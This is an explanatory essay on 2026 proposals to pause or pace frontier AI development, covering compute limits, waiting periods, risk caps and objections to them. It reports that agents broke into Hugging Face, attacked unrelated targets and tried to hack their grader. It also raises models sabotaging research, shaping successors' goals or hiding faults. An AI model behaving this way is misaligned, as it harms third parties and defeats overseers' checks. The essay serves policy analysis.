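# Pausing frontier AI development: the assumptions behind the proposals and the objections from political economy

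## What a pause on frontier AI means and who has called for one

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary halt to a defined part of the work of building the most capable AI systems. Most supporters want governments to impose the halt and keep it in force until safety research catches up. The idea reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for AI developers to stop their largest projects for six months. By December 2026, two US senators were asking for a pause, and the heads of several leading AI companies had endorsed the milder step of deliberately slowing progress.

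Supporters of a pause assume that AI companies race recklessly when nobody restrains them, that researchers and officials would use the extra time well, and that the public can trust governments with the power to stop a private company's research. Not everyone shares these assumptions. Some critics accept the first two but oppose a pause because they reject the third, and much of the argument in 2026 has been of this kind.

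### Frontier AI, compute and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent, a program that carries out long strings of actions on a computer by itself. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four companies as the biggest developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta and companies in China also build large models. The frontier changes as developers release more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, and the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anyone who drafts a pause therefore has to choose a criterion for which projects it covers, and a criterion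 that covers a handful of projects in one year may cover dozens a few years later.

Developers make these models in training runs, in which computers pass enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This processing power is called compute. Companies use it both to train new models and to run finished ones for their users, which engineers call inference. The difference matters for policy because a government could halt training and leave customers with the models they already have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest enforcing a temporary pause this way, by making companies use all their compute to serve outside users. Compute also attracts regulators because inspectors can count physical chips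 and data centres.

Much of the urgency in 2026 comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Writers use the term in a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a process that he says has already begun across the industry. The looser sense is more useful here because the dispute is about what to do before such a system exists.

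As evidence, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. This is a rough measure, since eight times the code need not mean eight times the progress. But OpenAI described a similar speedup of its own work in September, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down. The worry is that if each generation of models shortens the work on the next, people will have less and less time to test each one.

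### Pause, pacing, ban and pause authority

People in this debate use "pause", "slowdown" and "ban" loosely, and some of their quarrels come from nothing else.

A pause is a temporary halt, such as the small one OpenAI carried out in the summer of 2026. The company stopped training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). It did so voluntarily, and no other company had to stop.

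Pacing slows gains in AI capabilities without halting development. Anthropic offered an example at the end of November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. It may still train other models during those 14 days. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

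A ban has no planned end, or ends only when a stated condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work, until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories early on, and the institute's page later showed about 134,000.

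Pause authority is the legal or practical power to order a pause or slowdown, decide whom it covers and end it. A government can hold this power for years without using it. In a September 2026 post, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, asked for a version of it in the form of a national law that requires tests of frontier models and lets the government block those that prove unsafe (quoted in Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. By mid-July 2026, it had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

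The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a procedure for reviewing models. The sponsors call the pause temporary, but it has no end date. If Congress never funded the regulator, or the regulator never finished its rules, the pause would in effect be a ban.

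Several people quoted in the press as supporters of a slowdown reject a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also says that pacing does not mean stopping, and he expects progress to stay rapid but slower than it could be.

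Other endorsements are conditional. Sen. Bernie Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March 2026. The bill text from his office cites Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as willing to support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, which is well short of supporting a pause by one country.

Those who do want a halt don't think pacing is enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver has to stop the car.

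### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write common safety protocols, with independent auditors to check that companies followed them. The signatories also asked policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm, among other measures.

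The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explains that the request applied to a very small pool of developers and did not cover all AI research or products already on the market. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading company adopted the pause. Critics would return to the letter's phrase "at least" six months, which set a minimum length for the pause but no maximum.

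The second landmark came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They addressed only the US government, and asked it to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. As Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that society might then need more time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

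A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The number soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) reported that many senior people signed, among them Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Ordinary employees were less likely to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

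The movement included companies as well as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself. In the comments that thezvi collects, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the drafters had understated the danger to win signatures.

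The issue entered national politics in September. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on the 3rd, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Within a week, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

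In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to let in outside evaluators and asked governments to help coordinate the pace of development. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, and Altman agreed soon after noon. That evening, Hassabis said the direction was correct but details still had to be settled.

The industry was far from unanimous. Huamani reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted each company to handle its own safety, and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws because market forces were already at work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears.

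By the end of the year politicians were asking for more than the companies had offered. In an interview published by TIME on 7 December (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*), Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Guardrails can be much weaker than a pause, however, so the poll does not show how many would back Slotkin or Sanders.

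### Political economy and the four objections

Political economy is the study of how the interests and incentives of officials, companies and voters shape what a policy does in practice. Supporters of a pause reason this way about companies when they argue that competition pushes well-meaning managers to move too fast. Critics apply the same reasoning to the people who would run the pause. They raise four objections, none of which depends on AI being safe.

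The first concerns discretion, officials' freedom to use their own judgement where no rule settles a case. Under a law against "unsafe" models, an official must decide what counts as unsafe, and that official may be incompetent or have a grudge against a particular company. Lifland and colleagues, themselves advocates, would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government enforce a ceiling on it, but they concede that this subjective system is more vulnerable to "government malice and/or incompetence" than their simpler limits.

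Critics also suspect that a pause would protect the leading companies. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise take their appeals as a bid for regulatory capture.

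Another objection is that a pause could become permanent. Officials who lift a pause will be blamed for any disaster that follows, but few people will ever trace the lack of a medicine to a pause that lasted too long. Even some people who want the option to slow down share this fear. In the comment on the July letter, Viemccoy promised to fight against pausing forever and against a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

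The last objection is that a country that pauses its own companies does not stop those in rival states. Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and that if they slow down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. On that reasoning, the United States could slow down modestly without falling behind, but a long pause would need China to take part.

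## How the proposed pauses would work

The strength of the four objections depends on the design of the pause. Proposals differ in what they would stop, what would trigger the pause, who would decide, how the decision would be enforced and how the pause would end.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the AI policy writer Leicht (2026) sorts ways of slowing AI into three types. Input limits restrict the resources used to build AI, above all compute. Safety gates hold a company back until it meets a standard, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would combine all three in sequence.

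### Halting construction, training runs or dangerous models

The bluntest way for a government to limit inputs is to stop the construction of data centres, which house the chips. In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to do this. Congress would decide once, by passing the law, and no official would have to find a particular model dangerous. Enforcement at home would be fairly easy because a large data centre is hard to hide. The bill also includes strict controls on chip exports to stop the industry from regrouping abroad, as Leicht explains in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). Leicht, who opposes the bill, expects a halt in construction to crash the AI market and so stop progress. The first effects might be milder, since companies could presumably keep training models in their existing data centres.

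Moderate Democrats, including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the bill within hours as "idiocy" and "China First", though the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy. Leicht predicts that any version that could pass would depend on people who care more about jobs, wealth or the environment than about catastrophic risk. In negotiations, the sponsors might keep the halt but lose the export controls. Construction could then move abroad, and the law would slow AI development less worldwide than in the United States.

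The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt any training run above a set amount of compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Regulatory proposals often mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a first ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a speed limit for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. A cluster a hundred times slower would take just under four months, so a regulator has to monitor the total compute used as well as the speed of the cluster.

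Compute is only a proxy for danger, as Al Ramiah and colleagues admit. They prefer it to safety tests because a test can find only the dangers that someone thought to look for, and because a compute limit applies before the model exists. But a fixed limit goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. A training run of a size that was harmless one year might not be harmless two years later. The white paper would therefore have an expert panel revise the limit, using broad tests of ability as a guide. If a new model matched the previous best with much less compute, the panel would lower the limit. The European Union's AI Act provides a precedent, since it lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without the full Parliament's approval.

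To enforce the limit, manufacturers would build tamper-proof caps into chips, and governments would keep a registry of where the chips went and require sellers to check who their buyers were. Export controls and production quotas would restrict the supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, where employers withhold most of the tax and auditors look for cheating afterwards. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready. They designed the scheme to be global, but a single government could apply the same threshold to companies in its own territory.

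Under an older plan, developers would pause only after someone had found a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons. A developer whose model failed would stop training it, cancel its release and do the same with similar models. It would also restrict customers' access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Other developers would then receive a warning and pause work on similar models. During the pause, the first developer would isolate the model, find out why it had failed and try to make it safer. Work would resume once the developers had met certain safety thresholds.

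Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any client's model failed its tests. In the fourth version, the law would require both the tests and the pause. A voluntary agreement may break antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude, because competitors would be jointly holding back products. The plan also does not define how badly a model must do to fail, or how alike two models must be to count as "similar". Without those definitions, whoever runs the tests largely decides how much of the industry stops. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 resembled the first part of the plan, but nothing obliged its competitors to stop too.

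A court could order a halt without any new law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those laws are general, so if the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to specify, in enough detail for engineers to follow, which models count as most advanced, which work on them must stop and what would persuade the court to lift the order. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court.

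### From a temporary halt to a cap on risk

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI might progress, published four options for the United States in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues developed the options in less than a week and call them tentative. They propose starting with the option that needs the least preparation and moving towards ones that work better but are harder to run.

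Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary halt to all improvement in frontier capabilities, including those of models that a company uses only internally. All compute would have to serve outside users, so an auditor who found chips training a new model would have proof of a violation, and nobody would have to judge whether the model was dangerous. The halt would end once the government had a system ready that would let training resume. They might skip the halt if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

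The second option lets training resume but leaves little compute for it. In an example from Lifland and colleagues, a company must spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. So that auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish all code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. It could still use some of that 25% to make its models more capable, but its competitors would get the results for free.

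Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and spends half of them on research to make its models more capable. Under the new rule, 70,000 chips must serve customers and 25,000 must do published safety work, which leaves 5,000. The company's private research shrinks from 50,000 chips to at most 5,000, a cut of at least 90%. A training run that used to occupy 50,000 chips for two months would take at least 20 months, and longer in practice, because the company would need some of the 5,000 chips for other things, such as confidential security work and its own staff's use of AI.

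Because the limit is a percentage, it loosens as the company grows. With a million chips, 5% is 50,000, as many as the company used for research before the limit. If it doubled its stock of chips every year, it would reach that point in a little over three years. Lifland and colleagues expect the government to adjust the shares by measuring how capable the models have become. They suggest using an overall score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with some secret tests that companies can't prepare for. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) instead suggests fixing the limit on compute for AI research in advance, either at zero or at 10% of companies' compute spending at the end of 2026, so that new chips would not raise it.

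Any limit of this kind depends on companies reporting honestly. Leicht finds input limits easy to measure but worries that companies could easily game them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a way to check companies' reports. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. AI and human reviewers would then classify each job by whether it helped to make models more capable. Because older chips do less work per hour than new ones, the company would convert its chip use into a common unit before publishing the totals, which an independent auditor would verify.

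In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. This is much gentler than the August example, which would have cut research to 5%. When a company trains new models on what its models produce for customers, part of the customer compute is also used for research, so they count that part as capabilities work. They estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year.

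Auditors have a harder job under the November version because they have to decide what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean define it as anything that makes models more capable at all, but say that they can't draw the line crisply. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably may well make it both safer and more useful. The August plan required publication, which removed the need to classify such work.

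A plan from IFP, a think tank in Washington, first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. A company could carry on as before until it crossed a threshold. Incentives would then encourage it to move compute and talent from that work to serving users and building new applications, or to making automated research safer.

The third option in the August plan, an alternative to compute shares, limits which AI models companies may use for their own research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that anyone using a model for AI research should wait until perhaps nine months after it finished training. A model completed in January could then serve customers at once but could not help build its successors until October. The delay weakens the loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. It also postpones when a model could sabotage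 research or secretly shape its successor to share its goals. An auditor can easily check when a model finished training, but it is harder to tell which of an engineer's thousands of exchanges with a model count as AI research.

The last option caps the risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors, instead of a proxy for it. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a disaster of similar scale, below 1% per month. A company that stayed at 1% for a year would create a total risk of about 11%, so the exact ceiling would matter a great deal. In principle, this rule targets risk more directly than the other three. A company with a strong case that its next model was safe could move quickly. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if these were ten times less efficient.

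Nobody knows how to measure the risk. Westover, writing on the same project's blog in November, argues that no one can yet make a convincing case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would be under pressure to approve models anyway, and companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Westover also objects to waiting for a model to fail its assessment, because that leaves no margin for error. He would start with a cruder limit, such as the one on compute or a six-month version of the age limit, while researchers worked out how to assess risk properly.

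### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's proposal is less drastic, and companies would continue to train new models under it. His September essay set out three steps: embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's; joint work by democratic governments and the industry on the pace of AI; and coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. Anthropic took the first step voluntarily, and in October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices.

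In November, Amodei developed the second step into five principles for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

A company would assess a model's risks when it started training it and again when it started using it internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's second principle, under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or stop the company from training it further or using it internally. Amodei wants a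 well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Embedded evaluators, the third principle, would check from inside the company whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as it described them. Parekh compares these evaluators to bank supervisors. Their findings could give officials a better basis for blocking a model than a report written by the company.

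The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the terms quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones could not be used to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days after it finished training. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company's researchers could keep using their previous model.

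Amodei's fifth principle would control how fast capabilities grow across the whole industry. The government would set capability thresholds and block any model that reached one without matching improvements in safety and security. This safety gate requires someone to decide how much improvement is enough. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, for the reasons Westover gives, but he still supports the government's power to block models. He expects the judgements to be disputed under any procedure, but he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

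The federal law would mostly set a minimum. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that a company that complied should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. A company could therefore pass every federal test and still face a halt under state law.

The waiting period is the easiest of the five principles to model, and it seems to delay progress less than one might expect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because the previous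 model is nearly as good as the new one. Both estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. He also assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027, but under Amodei's wording a company might avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater".

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is weaker still. Lifland thinks it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended as a sign of the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Because its research continued in the meantime,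 Lifland's model predicts that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### Which designs leave the most to officials' judgement

The table orders the designs by how much judgement officials and auditors would have to exercise once a rule was in force, from least to most. The order gives less weight to the political choice to adopt the rule.

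| Design | What stops | Trigger | Who decides | Enforcement | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | New construction | The law takes effect | Congress | Site inspections and chip export controls | Congress acts again |
| Temporary halt | All gains in frontier capabilities | A government order | The government | Auditors check that all compute serves outside users | The government replaces it with a milder limit |
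| Compute threshold | Training runs above a set size | A run exceeds the limit | Regulators and an expert panel | Chip caps, registries and audits | Regulators raise the limit |
| Nine-month age limit | Use of newer models for AI research | The date a model finishes training | The government sets the period | Auditors check how staff use models | Each model reaches the required age |
| Minimum compute shares | Most private capabilities research | The rule takes effect | The government sets the shares | Audits and compulsory publication | The government relaxes the shares |
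| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to improve later ones | The company finishes training such a model | A qualified agency | A legal duty, with evaluators inside companies | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency chooses |
| Coordinated pausing | Work on the failed model and similar ones | A failed evaluation | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Public pressure, contracts or law | Developers meet safety thresholds |
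| Amodei's blocking power | Release, training or internal use | A finding of unacceptable risk | The government | Compulsory tests and evaluators inside companies | The government withdraws the block |
| Cap on assessed risk | Activities that would exceed the cap | An assessor's estimate | Outside assessors and the government | Continuing assessment | The estimate falls below the cap |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Development of the most advanced models | A ruling against the companies | A judge | A court order | The court lifts the order |

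The highest-ranked designs are easy to apply because they don't depend on most of what makes one model more dangerous than another. An inspector can see a building site, and an auditor can check whether every chip is being used to serve customers. The temporary halt ranks below the data-centre moratorium because the government has to decide when the halt's replacement is ready. A compute threshold is just as mechanical on any given day, but the panel can change which projects it covers by raising or lowering it.

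The middle of the list is harder to order. The nine-month limit depends on a date, while compute shares require repeated decisions about how far to adjust them. The revised version from November would also require auditors to classify research, which would move compute shares down a place or two. Amodei's waiting period requires judgment as well as counting days, because an agency must first decide whether the new model is significantly more capable and may then extend the wait.

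Some triggers for a pause require officials to judge how dangerous a system is. A failed evaluation gives them a test result to rely on, if the regulator has published the passing score in advance. "Unacceptable risk" has no such score, and Amodei's administrative process would set the procedure for deciding but not the standard for what counts as unacceptable. A risk cap looks more exact because it is a number, but officials would compare it with a risk estimate that would be largely opinion until assessors have better methods.

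The lawsuit comes last because no AI law would settle any of the five points in advance. The judge would have to decide all of them, though in open court and subject to appeal.

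## The case for a pause and what the extra time would buy

Every design for a pause, from a ban on building data centres to a cap on risk, depends on the same argument. It has five premises:

1. AI capabilities are improving faster than researchers' ability to make AI systems safe.
2. Extra time would narrow that gap.
3. AI companies will not slow down enough by themselves.
4. Governments can make them slow down.
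5. The power that governments need for this would cost less than the danger it removes.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most of the political dispute is about companies and governments, but even a perfectly run pause would be pointless if safety research is already keeping up or if researchers could do nothing useful with more time.

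### Is safety falling behind?

AI capabilities are clearly improving quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour ones. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

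Safety has no comparable measure. Researchers can count incidents, but a rising count may only mean that companies are running more agents. People who think safety is falling behind therefore argue from particular failures, above all the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

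That forecast assumes that alignment stays at its current level while capabilities grow. Alignment might improve, since companies study such failures to prevent them. But Amodei adds that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so one company's carelessness is not enough to explain them.

Much depends on how far AI is already speeding up AI research, and outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Legislators therefore have to rely on the judgement of people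 who have seen more but are themselves uncertain.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to think that the usual tests overstate progress towards self-improvement. Most of these tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on such tests and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Companies have released stronger models since, so the test needs repeating, which they plan to do regularly. Anthropic's account from June is compatible with theirs. The company reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while people still supplied the goal.

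The first premise is probably right that capabilities are outpacing developers' ability to control them, though nobody has measured the size of the gap. Capabilities are growing fast, partly with AI's help, and developers have not stopped their agents from misbehaving in serious ways.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense when the Future of Life Institute asked for it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that studying those dangers in such models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these faults, so researchers can provoke a fault, change the training and see whether it goes away. He believes that spending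 an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first half of this, since a model from 2023 could not have given researchers anything like it to study. It is less clear that a remedy that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones, because a stronger model might hide a fault that a weaker one displays.

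Others doubt that a year or two would be nearly enough. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that adequate protection would take huge advances in information security and alignment science, and that even decades might not be enough. He added that if it were up to him alone, the world would pause immediately. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so more people or AI agents would not shorten it. If that is right, a two-year pause would cover between a fifteenth and a fifth of the work.

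The disagreement is partly about what kind of problem alignment is. In his November essay, Amodei argues that careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small, so time spent on them is worthwhile. He rejects the view that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness can make things much worse and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts the rest of his claim without arguing for it, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

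Even if Amodei is right about the value of a year or two, the measures he proposes may not provide that much time. Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then add 84 days in total, and only if no progress happened during each wait. On the same generous assumption, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, but Lifland estimated that a wait of that length would add only about two months, because research would continue with the previous model. Amodei's argument therefore supports a stronger policy than the one he proposes, unless the power to block models would add most of the missing time.

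### Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers with weak models

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She said safety research depends on a feedback loop in which researchers watch how a model behaves, choose a correction and see whether it works. In her view, a pause would break this loop by restricting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align fairly well.

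Belrose thought history supported her objection to a pause. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and speculation would become accepted because nobody could test it. She also argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for instance, made them both better behaved and more useful, so a government that froze one kind of research might also freeze the other.

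One critic, commenting on Belrose's essay, called her claim that safety research needs larger models suspect. Amodei's remark about bacteria makes much the same point as Belrose did, but it also shows why her objection to a pause is weaker now. A pause in December 2026 would leave researchers with models that can break into other companies' computers, which would give them plenty to study. They would also have far better help, because a model that can carry out a well-specified experiment can do so for safety research. This help would be limited if AI agents are still poor at open-ended work, since deciding what to test is a large part of alignment research.

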